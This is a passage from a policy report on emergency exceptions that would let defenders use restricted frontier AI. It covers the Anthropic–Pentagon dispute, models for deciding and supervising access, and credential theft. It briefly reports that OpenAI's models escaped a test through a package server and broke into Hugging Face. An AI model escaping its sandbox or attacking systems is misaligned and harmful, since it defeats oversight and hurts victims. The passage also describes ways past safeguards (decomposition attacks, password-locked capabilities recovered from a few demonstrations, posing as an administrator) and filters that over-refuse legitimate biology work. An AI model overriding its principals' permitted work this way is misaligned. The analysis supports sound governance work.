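An order under the act could have quickly overridden a contractual limit if the courts had accepted the order, but it could not have removed a refusal trained into the model. The act is therefore a poor substitute for an exception agreed in advance.

Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon did not use the act. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Michael was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei on 4 March, the day the designation letter arrived, and wrote that they were "very close".

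Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the ban and one designation were unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism of the government. That designation was made under a law about sabotage by an "adversary". On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the other designation, which was made under a law covering the risk that "any person" may disrupt a system. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the two judges in the majority did not require malicious intent, but the dissenting judge would have.

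Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the court would grant the request, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Californian injunction blocks one designation, but the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its contracts under the other (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

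The ruling in Washington matters to any developer that wants to approve emergency uses case by case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a deployed copy of Claude. The majority still found a risk in how the company trained the model and in the Pentagon's uncertainty about whether Claude would perform when needed. A government may now treat a developer's vague emergency terms as a security risk in themselves.

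Part of that uncertainty arose after US forces used Claude in the January operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic employee asked the defence contractor Palantir about the model's role, and a Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon, according to Albergotti. Anthropic denied that it had expressed concern, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. An exception should name one contact on each side, so that nobody has to infer a company's position from a question passed along by a contractor.

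### What a written exception would have settled

An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, which leaves the military no time to negotiate. A clause could have let the military use Claude to detect, track and intercept missiles without asking first, and required it to report the use within a day. Anthropic says it had offered something close to this.

Such a clause would have reduced the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic during an attack, but not afterwards, because the company would still have trained the next model and could have declined to renew the contract. Dependence clearly worried the administration. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum in June called for national security AI that is controllable and protected from unauthorised interference.

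The clause would not have settled who sets the limits on military use. A Pentagon official objected to having the limits at all, telling Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception". Thayer (2026), who had backed the government in the Washington case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Maven project on AI for analysing drone footage, thought Anthropic's red lines were reasonable and the models were not ready for fully autonomous weapons. The legal publication Lawfare, which Albergotti quotes, objected that a defence secretary and a chief executive were haggling over terms that Congress should set.

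An exception requires a rule that the parties accept, and here they did not accept one. If Anthropic did offer to allow missile defence in December, as it maintains, the parties had largely settled the emergency case and then fought over ordinary use.

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, handles urgency in two ways. It generally requires senior officials to review such a weapon before development and again before fielding. The 2023 version lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive this senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. It also exempts some weapons from senior review, including human-supervised systems that protect bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. These defences must work within seconds, whereas the waiver is for needs that leave time to ask a particular official.

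Drafters of an AI exception can copy this division, but the waiver lifts only the Pentagon's own restriction. An urgently needed weapon that ran on Claude might have required both the Deputy Secretary's waiver and Anthropic's consent. A contract that relied on the term "autonomous weapons" would also be open to dispute, because there is a lack of agreement about what the term means, as Tan (2026) describes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Naming the task instead, such as intercepting missiles, avoids much of this problem.

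### Four ways to assign the decision

The table compares the possible deciders. Its last two columns suggest a remedy for each weakness.

| Who activates | Who can block | Who could abuse it | If the decider is unreachable | If the decider has an interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Staff who favour big customers or hide the company's failures | The on-call deputy decides | Another developer or a public body decides |
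| The government | Officials, and the developer if no contract binds it | Officials who reward supporters or punish critics | A deputy named in the order decides | A court or independent agency reviews the decision |
| Both together | Either one | Both, if they want the same thing | A default agreed in advance applies | The other party can refuse |
| A vetted user | Nobody at first, though the developer can suspend the account | The user, or a thief with the user's account | A second named person in the organisation acts | It always has one, so an outsider reviews every use |

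#### The developer

A developer can change its own filters and accounts within minutes and knows best what its models can do, but it may also be involved in the incident. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July turned out to be OpenAI's models. If Hugging Face had asked OpenAI for emergency access before anyone knew this, OpenAI would have been judging a request from an investigation that was about to expose its own mistake. Nothing suggests that OpenAI would have refused, but the terms of an exception should require someone other than the developer to decide such a request.

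A developer also has an incentive to be too cautious in ordinary cases, because the public may blame it for a release that goes wrong but will rarely hear about a small clinic it turned away.

Developers have written emergency clauses into their safety policies, mainly to free themselves from their own limits. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, based the safeguards for each model on how dangerous the model was. It allowed Anthropic to loosen these restrictions substantially if AI could help defend against an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public.

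This passage included something like a trigger and left the decision with Anthropic. It did not state which safeguards the company could loosen, for whom or for how long, and it did not require anyone outside the company to agree. Governments could advise, but a company racing a rival would have judged for itself whether that rival was reckless enough to justify loosening safeguards.

Anthropic's October 2024 revision allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without adequate protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had a similar provision and committed the company to announcing any change publicly. Both clauses are triggered by competitors' actions and would not help a hospital under attack. Neither company appears to have published a clause that gives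 outside defenders access to a withheld capability during an incident.

#### The government

Only a government can lift a government order, so it must take part in some exceptions, whatever its faults. It can also draw on intelligence that no company has when confirming an attack, and it answers to courts and voters.

The dispute with Anthropic illustrates how a government might abuse the power to activate the exception. Judge Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance". The D.C. Circuit disagreed about the designation before it and attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. Even on the D.C. Circuit's account, the government used a security power during a commercial negotiation. A ministry that controlled emergency access could put similar pressure on a hospital network or a state that had annoyed it.

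Urgency can weaken the safeguards too. The law the Washington court applied normally entitles a supplier to notice and a chance to respond before the government acts. An agency head may delay the notice if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, but must give it as soon as practicable. Mondaq reports that the court found the Pentagon had not followed the required procedure, but that the court treated this as a harmless error. Judge Lin, applying constitutional due process, found that the government had shown no urgency that justified skipping the hearing. An exception's terms should therefore state what happens to a release or refusal if the decider skips a required step.

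*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a new government agency that would make decisions under stricter rules. It would review acute threats from AI models within 72 hours, issue a temporary order and publish a written finding within 30 days. Its orders would lapse if it missed its deadlines. Its leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms, Congress would fund it so that it did not depend on industry fees, and the courts could review its decisions. Congress has not passed such a law.

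Rasser designed the agency to restrict models, but it could also approve releases. To keep the emergency review fast, the proposal limits it to a specific claim, which the agency would check against tests it had already run. Even so, 72 hours might suit an outbreak but would be too long for an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. Staffing is another obstacle, since the Commerce Department's testing centre, which would form the agency's technical core, has about 30 people.

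Lobbying would remain a problem. Rasser complains that the June shutdown depended on which chief executive had which secretary's phone number. The outcome of a request to release a model could depend on the same thing, unless the agency had to record every contact about the request.

#### Both together

Requiring two approvals makes a wrongful release less likely and a wrongful refusal more likely. Suppose that each decider can be reached within an hour 90% of the time and would fall for 10% of false requests. If these failures are independent, both deciders can be reached 81% of the time, and a false request deceives both 1% of the time. If either could approve alone, an applicant would reach at least one of them 99% of the time, but up to 19% of false requests would succeed.

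Adding a deputy on each side who is equally easy to reach raises the chance of reaching someone on both sides from 81% to about 98%. The check on false requests stays as strong, as long as an applicant refused by one person cannot then ask the deputy. These numbers are invented, and real failures would often coincide. A large attack could cut off both parties' phones, and the same forged evidence could convince both.

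The exception also needs a rule for when an approver does not respond. A Pentagon memorandum of September 2026 on counter-drone equipment offers a partial model. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, an applicant who gets no answer within 30 days notifies the Secretary's office. The memorandum also assigns each approval an owner, a deadline and a route to a higher official, and requires a signed explanation for every rejection. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment.

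Thirty days is a reasonable time to wait for an answer when buying equipment, but an AI exception would need one within perhaps 30 minutes. Escalation also fails if nobody at the next level answers. In that case, silence should count as consent for a short period if the expected harm from misuse is low, as with reading logs, and as refusal if it is high, as with redesigning a virus.

#### A vetted user

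Letting a user activate the exception alone avoids delay, but the user always has an interest in the outcome and may have lost control of the account. As the nuclear and hospital examples showed, this arrangement works when few people can activate the exception and someone independent reads the reports.

The Pentagon was in nearly this position with Claude, because Anthropic could neither see nor stop what the Pentagon did with it. A monitor on the government version recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. A review by the developer would therefore have depended on what the Pentagon chose to disclose. Classified work would need a reviewer with a security clearance and no part in the operation, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee.

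The right arrangement depends on the capability. For defensive analysis, vetted users should be able to switch off filters themselves, with an automatic notice to the developer. For a model that writes working exploits, both the developer and a public agency should approve the exception. The developer should not decide alone when its own product caused the incident, nor should a ministry when the applicant is a political opponent or a company it is negotiating with.

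### Defenders in allied countries

Defenders outside the United States depend on an American company and the American government, and have little influence over either. The June export-control order cut them off along with everyone else. A defender such as a power company in Lyon cannot base its plans on talks between heads of state. European leaders met President Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit in Evian during the suspension, but according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, they did not discuss the order and the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

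Under the AI Act, the European Union's AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them for risks and appoint independent experts to help. These powers do not entitle a European hospital to use a model during an attack. RUSI also wants published criteria for each tier of access and some recourse for those left out. Foreign applicants need that recourse most because they cannot easily lobby in Washington.

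An ally could reduce its dependence by running the model itself. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries control the servers on which a finished model runs, because few can afford to train a leading one. They also suggest that countries in the same region pool their capacity. A government can run even a closed model independently of its developer. Anthropic could not alter or shut down the Pentagon's version of Claude once the military had deployed it. An allied government might ask for a copy on similar terms, but the developer would have to trust that government to protect the model from theft, and Washington might have to license the transfer.

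Suppliers' promises offer weaker protection. RUSI cites Microsoft's promise to European customers to go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its services. Litigation helps in a long dispute but is too slow for an emergency. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic filed an emergency motion on 11 March asking the court in Washington to suspend its designation, and the judges took until 8 April to refuse.

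Rasser proposes that allied governments first recognise each other's security evaluations, then agree common testing standards, and align their export controls only in the long term. An emergency licence is a much smaller step and need not wait for these. The US government would issue it in advance to named foreign agencies, such as a national cyber centre. During an incident, that agency would confirm the facts and vouch for the responders, and the developer would open their accounts without asking the US government again. The licence would also have to state whether it stays valid after a later export-control order, because without that protection another government letter could cancel it.

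## Limiting what is released and to whom

The harm an activated exception can cause depends on what the developer releases and to whom. A hospital that needs someone to explain a piece of malicious code does not need a model that writes new attacks. The terms should therefore define several levels of release, and the deciders should choose the most limited one that meets the need.

### The ladder of release

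The table is ordered from least exposure to most. Its starting times are rough estimates for a developer that has already vetted the users and prepared their accounts.

| Release | Use in a crisis | Time to start | What could leak | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert service: the developer's staff run the queries and return results | Explaining malicious code, reading a log, checking a repair | Hours, with experts on call | The victim's data and the results | It can stop at any time |
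| Relaxed filter: one category of request opens for named accounts | Large volumes of analysis that a filter would block | Minutes | Answers in that category | Access yes, answers no |
| Specialised model: named organisations get a model trained to refuse less | Proving that a flaw is exploitable, testing a fix | Minutes to hours | Working exploits or biological designs | Access yes, answers no |
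| Withheld model: named organisations get a general model that the public cannot use | Problems that released models fail to solve | Hours to days | Dangerous answers in many fields | Access yes, answers no |
| Weights: an organisation gets its own copy of the model | Work on networks cut off from the outside | Days or longer | The whole model | No |

An expert service limits misuse because the victim receives only results, which the developer's staff can check first. Anthropic allows a similar arrangement in which staff at approved security firms use Claude and customers receive only finished work that those staff have reviewed. An expert service could run out of capacity, because a flaw in widely used software may produce hundreds of victims at once. Outside experts also don't know the victim's network, so someone who does has to answer their questions. In biology, an approved laboratory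 could provide the service, as in the earlier example of a laboratory that returned checked results to hospitals.

Relaxing a filter helps when the filter is blocking the work, which LatchBio found was the case for most of GPT-5.5's refusals in biology. Developers can already relax filters one field at a time. For example, Anthropic's cyber programme leaves its biology safeguards unchanged, and Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for those. An emergency exception could be narrower still, allowing a model to analyse malicious code but not to write exploits.

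A withheld model is harder to share safely because it can do more than the emergency requires. A utility that receives one for its hacking ability may also get access to its knowledge of virology unless the biology filters stay on. The developer also has to finish any missing safeguards before the crisis.

Emergency exceptions should not cover the release of model weights, because an exception has to expire and nobody can take back weights once they are released. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the whole model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, as *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recounts. A government that needs its own copy of the weights should negotiate for it outside an emergency, as the Pentagon did.

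Responders can't try each size of release in turn while an intruder is in the network, so the terms should state a starting point for each kind of task, such as a relaxed filter for reading logs or a specialised model for testing exploits. Whoever approves a larger release should have to write down why the starting point is not enough.

### What an exception should never cover

Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier of its cyber programme, including mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it fails), physical damage, extortion and election interference. An exception should keep these prohibitions, since none of these activities helps to repair a system. It should also cover only systems that the user owns or has permission to examine, because victims who strike back at an attacker's machines could harm someone uninvolved. The models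 that attacked Hugging Face worked partly from an environment belonging to an uninvolved customer of Modal, and a counterattack might have hit that customer.

No exception should let users directly request changes that make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape immunity. Direct release of such a capability failed the earlier illustrative calculation even when the outbreak was certain to be real. Vaccine researchers have a legitimate reason to ask which mutations will escape immunity, but the terms should require those questions to go to an approved laboratory.

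Users should not be able to retrain the model or edit its safeguards. Hurel and colleagues rate this type of access as the riskiest, and point out that such changes persist and affect everyone who later uses the altered model.

### The NTI framework for biological tools

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes rules for who should be able to use which AI tools trained on biological data, such as programs that design proteins or predict how a virus will behave. The report, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sorts these tools into four risk levels. For each level, it sets one requirement for users who get the full model and another for users who send requests to a model that stays on its host's computers.

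| Risk level of the tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Those who also have a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Those who also have a specific project that needs it | Those who also have a reason to use it |

Above the lowest level, hosting reduces the requirement by one step because the host can monitor use and keep the safeguards in place. Users need a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group to show that they are identifiable and legitimate. Before accepting a user's reason, the host checks identity more closely, for instance by video call, and looks for evidence of scientific work. To confirm a project, it may ask for funding documents or speak to a colleague who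 knows the plans.

An exception could use these checks with little change. A virologist at a provincial hospital could qualify for a hosted high-risk tool within an hour, provided they had an identity card and someone was available to make a video call. The full model would be harder to get because a project started the day before would not have a grant, though the hospital's director could confirm the project by phone.

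The framework has no faster procedure for an outbreak, so anyone drafting an exception would have to add on-call staff and a deadline for each check. Carter and Butchello also acknowledge that there is no established way to assign risk levels, so a host might have to classify a new tool while patients are waiting. Many academic developers lack the staff to check users at all. The checks are also better at establishing who people are than what they intend. The scientists whose potentially dangerous projects Anthropic reported stopping in September might well have passed them.

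### Wybitul's permissions for categories of request

NTI's levels apply to whole tools, but a general model such as Claude covers both harmless and dangerous subjects. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes attaching permissions to categories of content instead. Experts divide a field into small pieces of knowledge and rate each by how often it serves harmful purposes. The developer decides what proof a user needs for each category. While the model writes an answer, a classifier identifies the answer's category, and the system checks whether the user has the matching permission.

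In Wybitul's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and information about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. The system refuses borderline questions until the user supplies the required proof. This makes it harder to split a forbidden request into a series of innocent-looking questions, an approach known as a decomposition attack. Wybitul estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests.

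Such categories would allow an exception to be very narrow. For example, activating it could give a water utility's account access to malicious-code analysis for a week, while exploit writing and virology remained restricted.

Wybitul leaves several problems open. Nobody had tested classifiers on risk categories of this kind, and some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that harmless work also needs. Some countries don't issue the necessary certificates, so Wybitul suggests approving their researchers by hand for now. That would be slow in a crisis unless the developer did it beforehand. Linking people's names to their questions also creates a risk of surveillance. The proposal has no trigger or expiry, so an emergency exception would have to add both.

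Wybitul also proposed, but did not test, an alternative to the classifier. The developer would store sensitive knowledge in separate modules inside the model, where users without permission could not reach it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues have since built models with such modules (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026). Training text on virology, for example, always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the rest of the model. With that module removed, the model is much like one that never saw the text. When they tried to restore the knowledge by retraining on a small sample, the two kinds of model resisted about equally well. The largest model they built with modules had 5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

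In *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, Huang and Singh (2026) tested a way to switch access to restricted capabilities on and off, which could be used during an emergency. They added restricted components to two existing models, and a trusted permission record controlled whether the model used them, regardless of the wording of the request. A missing or malformed record counted as a refusal. In 64 test scenarios, including some where users posed as administrators, the restricted components never ran without permission. Switching the permission off and on again restored the earlier behaviour exactly. The components were less reliably useful, raising the success rate on one test of software tool use from 50.7% to 72.0% but making no clear difference on another. Huang and Singh also caution that the unrestricted part of a model may already have the same ability as the restricted components.

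A password that the user types into the prompt is much weaker protection. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) cites research in which a few demonstrations were enough to recover capabilities locked in this way. Until modules work in the largest models, an exception will have to rely on filters and separately trained models.

### Preparing the release step by step

Most of the work has to happen before the crisis:

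1. The developer verifies organisations and people. It checks the organisation's legal identity, who leads its security team and who can authorise work on its systems. Each organisation names two people who may request activation and gives a phone number that does not depend on its own network.

2. The developer issues dormant credentials, which are accounts whose restricted permissions stay off until activation. Daybreak already has something close to this. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, approval does not reduce the model's refusals until an administrator at the customer switches the access on for a particular project or group, which takes effect in about 10 to 15 minutes. In an emergency exception, the decider would have to unlock that switch first.

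3. The developer links each credential to categories of request. Anything outside them gets the normal safeguards, and so does a request with a missing or faulty permission. This default is safe, but it can produce puzzling refusals. OpenAI's guide devotes much of its length to finding the cause, such as a key from the wrong project, and responders should have a short checklist ready.

4. In the activated categories, the developer sets the filters to record requests instead of blocking them. The filters still label each request, so that a reviewer can find the unusual ones. Wybitul suggests a stricter variant for uncertain cases, in which someone reviews the answer before the user sees it. This suits biology better than an intrusion, where the delay would matter more.

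5. The developer caps the number of users, requests and systems. Hugging Face's log had about 17,000 events. Sent in batches of 50, it would have taken 340 requests, so a limit of 1,000 a day would have left room for repeats while hindering anyone who wanted to attack thousands of targets. Caps also make it harder to train a copy of the model on its answers, a form of theft that Hurel and colleagues describe. A responder who reaches the limit should be able to have it raised by phone.

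6. The organisation sets up an isolated environment with separate devices and no internet connection beyond what the task needs. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from their test through a server for installing software packages, so responders should load such packages beforehand. By default, OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber from outside programs only if they come from registered network addresses. A victim that disconnects its network during an attack would lose its usual address and should register a backup site too.

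7. Both sides test the way back. They activate the permission, send a harmless request that the normal filters would block, end the activation and send it again. The second attempt should fail, even from a session that someone left open or with an old key. OpenAI's changes can take 15 minutes to apply, which may be too long if the developer has to stop a thief. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, in case nobody remembers to close the account.

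### When the data cannot leave the victim

An incident log may contain working passwords, patients' names and the attacker's code. Hugging Face kept its incident data in its own network by using a local model. A contract or privacy law may forbid other victims from sending such data to an outside company.

The developer's monitoring makes this harder. Anthropic requires members of its cyber programme to let it retain data unless they are exempt. It keeps data from its most capable models for 30 days. It expected this rule to be unpopular, but in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) it defends the rule as essential for detecting attacks that span many requests. The reasoning is sound, since each request in such an attack may look harmless. But a hospital would leave a copy of its compromised passwords with another company for a month.

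Both companies have designed ways to monitor for misuse without reading customers' data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the logs stay in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Software searches the logs for signs of misuse and sends any alerts to the customer's staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system in which OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic planned to introduce its system in phases from autumn 2026, so a victim may not have it yet.

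These systems limit who stores and reads the data, but the hosted model still has to process it. They are also poorly suited to an intrusion, because an intruder who controls the victim's cloud account may be able to read or delete the logs, and the alerts go to an organisation that may have lost control of its own email. During an activation, the national cyber agency or another outsider should receive a copy of each alert.

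The victim's best available option is to send less data. The victim first cancels the passwords and keys that appear in the log, so that a leak would not expose working ones. This may warn the intruder, so the responders have to time it carefully. A script then replaces names with codes, and a local open-weight model does most of the sorting. The restricted model receives only the pieces the local model cannot explain, often the attacker's own code. The developer and the organisation should agree in advance how long the developer may keep those pieces and who may read them. If the law forbids sending even these pieces, the victim has to rely on the local model.

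### Organisations that are not on the list

A list that a developer makes in advance will leave out most small hospitals and utilities, and most institutions in poorer countries. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly those in the Global South. A clinic with one computer technician is also unlikely to apply for a programme it may never need.

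The best approach is to give access to regional response teams that organisations such as clinics can call, because vetting 30 teams is much easier than vetting 3,000 clinics. Each team goes through the vetting, holds the dormant credentials and practises with the model. The clinic only has to authorise the work and receives the finished results.

In the United States, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center could take on this role. It already provides threat information and incident support to thousands of public organisations, including utilities, hospitals and schools. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot with it that combines Daybreak access with training for a first group of public-sector and water-system defenders.

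The usual terms of access are an obstacle for a public response team that helps other organisations. OpenAI does not let ordinary Daybreak members pass access on to third parties, and its onboarding guide rules out security services for outside clients. Selected partner companies can offer such services, but a public response team might not be one of them. Anthropic allows these services with separate approval. A team should get permission in advance to help every organisation in its region, so that it does not have to apply again for each victim.

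A team can also run out of people. If ten analysts each handle one victim at a time and 60 clinics call, most of the clinics will have to wait. The team therefore needs a published order of priority that puts danger to life ahead of ability to pay. It also needs lasting funding. OpenAI wants defenders to use its $1 billion of subsidised support within about six months, so a crisis in late 2027 would require new money.

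For poorer countries, the closest plan comes from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine* (Carter and Olsen) describes an AI platform that would speed up vaccine design and require stricter checks for riskier tools. CEPI wants to define in advance clear, objective criteria for access. At a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026, participants wanted decisions about who is trustworthy to depend on the context.

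These aims conflict to some extent, because fixed criteria are quick to apply but may exclude a genuine laboratory with an unusual legal status. A regional health agency could apply the written criteria and also vouch for laboratories it knows that don't meet them. Foreign scientists may trust such an agency more readily than a US government platform, which Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought some would find difficult to join. Technical development of CEPI's platform has only just begun, so it has not yet been tested in an outbreak.

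### Stolen credentials

A few members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day in April 2026 when Anthropic announced its limited release. They reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), they guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's practices and still had access when the press reported the story later that month. They had reportedly not used the model for attacks, and Anthropic saw no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

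David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that each organisation Anthropic added made a leak more likely. Thousands of people at the participating companies probably had access.

Dormant credentials reduce this danger in ordinary times, because a thief cannot use them to access the restricted capability. Activation makes a stolen credential usable and the theft harder to notice, since genuine responders will also be logging in at odd hours from unfamiliar places. The thief may also have caused the incident and be reading the victim's email.

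The first protection is to activate credentials only for the organisations that need help. If 200 utilities hold dormant credentials and an attack hits ten of them, a credential stolen from any of the other 190 remains useless. The developer should also call the organisation back before each activation, and accept logins only from a clean device with a hardware security key.

Credentials should also expire quickly. Anthropic requires members of its cyber programme to replace their software's keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 even its lowest tier will stop accepting long-lived keys. A thief could use a seven-day key for half of a two-week activation. A key that lasts for one 12-hour shift would cut the thief's access to a fourteenth of that. The developer must also be able to suspend one user without cutting off the rest of the hospital.

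An insider could still misuse the access, and so could an attacker who takes over a responder's computer during a session. If a single stolen answer could cause a disaster, the developer should offer only the expert service, so that the victim never holds a credential for the model.

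## Supervising use, ending it and reviewing it

Short-lived keys and return calls limit what a thief can do. Further duties are needed to check whether genuine users keep to the terms and whether the emergency is over. These duties begin at activation and continue for months after access ends. Most of the records should go to an overseer outside the developer, the user and any agency that vouched for the user. An inspector general or a biosafety regulator could take this role. The times in the table are suggestions.

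| Duty | When | Who does it | Record it leaves | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | At activation | The developer's system | Who activated what, for whom and why | Secret or stolen activations |
| Live monitoring | While access is open | The developer's analysts, with alerts copied to the overseer | Labelled requests and alerts | Use outside the scope |
| First report | Within 24 hours | The lead responder | The facts of the incident and the tasks under way | Activation without an emergency |
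| Expiry | On a fixed date | The developer's system | When each credential stopped working | Forgotten access |
| Renewal | Before expiry | An official or panel that did not approve the activation | New evidence and reasons | Deciders who defend their own decision |
| Return to normal | Within an hour of expiry | The developer and the user; the overseer tests it | Test results and a list of outputs kept | Access that outlasts the exception |
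| After-action review | Within 60 days | The overseer | Findings, and repairs with due dates | A bad decision, trigger or filter |
| Publication | Within 90 days, and yearly totals | The overseer | A public summary | Drift that no single case reveals |

### The first day

The developer's automatic notice should go to the overseer and to the organisation's second named contact. If a thief activates the exception at night, that contact may be the first to realise that no colleague asked for it.

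Analysts who monitor the access need to know which events should raise an alarm. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, suggests a definition that includes near misses. Before deployment, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that its model poses no threat to national security. The developer would then have 24 hours to report any event it discovers that weakens a claim in that argument. The same method suits an emergency exception. If the decider approved access for five named people to examine one hospital's servers, a sixth user or a question about another organisation's servers would be reportable, even if it did no harm.

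Monitoring also takes staff. In the earlier example, Hugging Face's log required 340 requests. If the filters flagged 5% of them and each flag took five minutes to check, one analyst would need about an hour and a half. If forty companies each sent that many requests on the same day, they would produce 680 flags, or 57 hours of work. The developer would need seven or eight analysts to check them that day.

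The first report can be short. The lead responder explains what happened, why ordinary tools were not enough, what the team is using the model for, and whether any output could harm others. If no report arrives and nobody answers the phone, the developer should suspend any use of the model riskier than reading logs.

### Why access should end by default

Lauenroth (2025) explains in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* that, unless Congress acts, a permanent law continues and a law with a sunset provision (an expiry date) ends. Legislators tend to leave things as they are, so the default often decides the result. Similarly, a security team that has just survived an attack has little reason to close an account that is causing no trouble. If access expires, the people who want to keep it have to explain why they still need it, and they are the ones who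 know the incident best.

A written expiry date may have no effect. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) notes that a US emergency concerning Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late. Presidents have kept renewing it since. The credentials issued under an AI exception must therefore stop working when the exception expires.

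The right length depends on the cost of a renewal and the risk of each extra day. Let *L* be the number of days for which defenders need the access, *T* the length of each period, *r* the cost of one renewal in staff time and interrupted work, and *c* the expected misuse harm per day. On average the need will end about halfway through a period, which leaves *T*/2 days of useless access. The total cost of renewals and useless access is then roughly

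(*L*/*T*)*r* + (*T*/2)*c*, which is lowest when *T* = √(2*Lr*/*c*).

In the earlier web-server example, the expected harm from misuse was $4 million for a week's access, or about $570,000 a day. If defenders need access for 14 days and each renewal costs $250,000, the best renewal period is three and a half days. If the daily risk were a sixteenth as large, the best period would be 14 days. The formula assumes that the risk is spread evenly over time, so it does not suit virus design.

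Someone who did not approve the activation should decide on each renewal, except for the single automatic renewal suggested earlier for low-risk releases. That person should be able to narrow the scope but not widen it, because a wider release needs its own justification. Each successive renewal could also require more approvals, as with Ackerman's rising majorities.

### Fifty years of the National Emergencies Act

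The best-documented warning comes from US presidential emergencies, which expire after a year unless the president renews them. In 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in effect, according to Little, writing for the History Channel. The oldest was Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. According to POGO, a watchdog group, the act's main safeguards included the yearly expiry and a power for Congress to end an emergency without the president's signature. The act also required Congress to consider every six months whether each emergency should end.

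The number in force has since grown. The Congressional Research Service counted 30 at the start of February 2019 (Aftergood, 2019), and a Senate report counted 34 that autumn (FAS, 2019). The Brennan Center's list of 24 June 2026 contains 91 declarations, 47 of which a president had issued or renewed within the previous year. The status of a few others is unclear, and The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number in force at 48.

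The oldest US national emergency still in force dates from 14 November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026) extended it for another year on 3 November, partly because the two countries are still carrying out agreements they made in January 1981.

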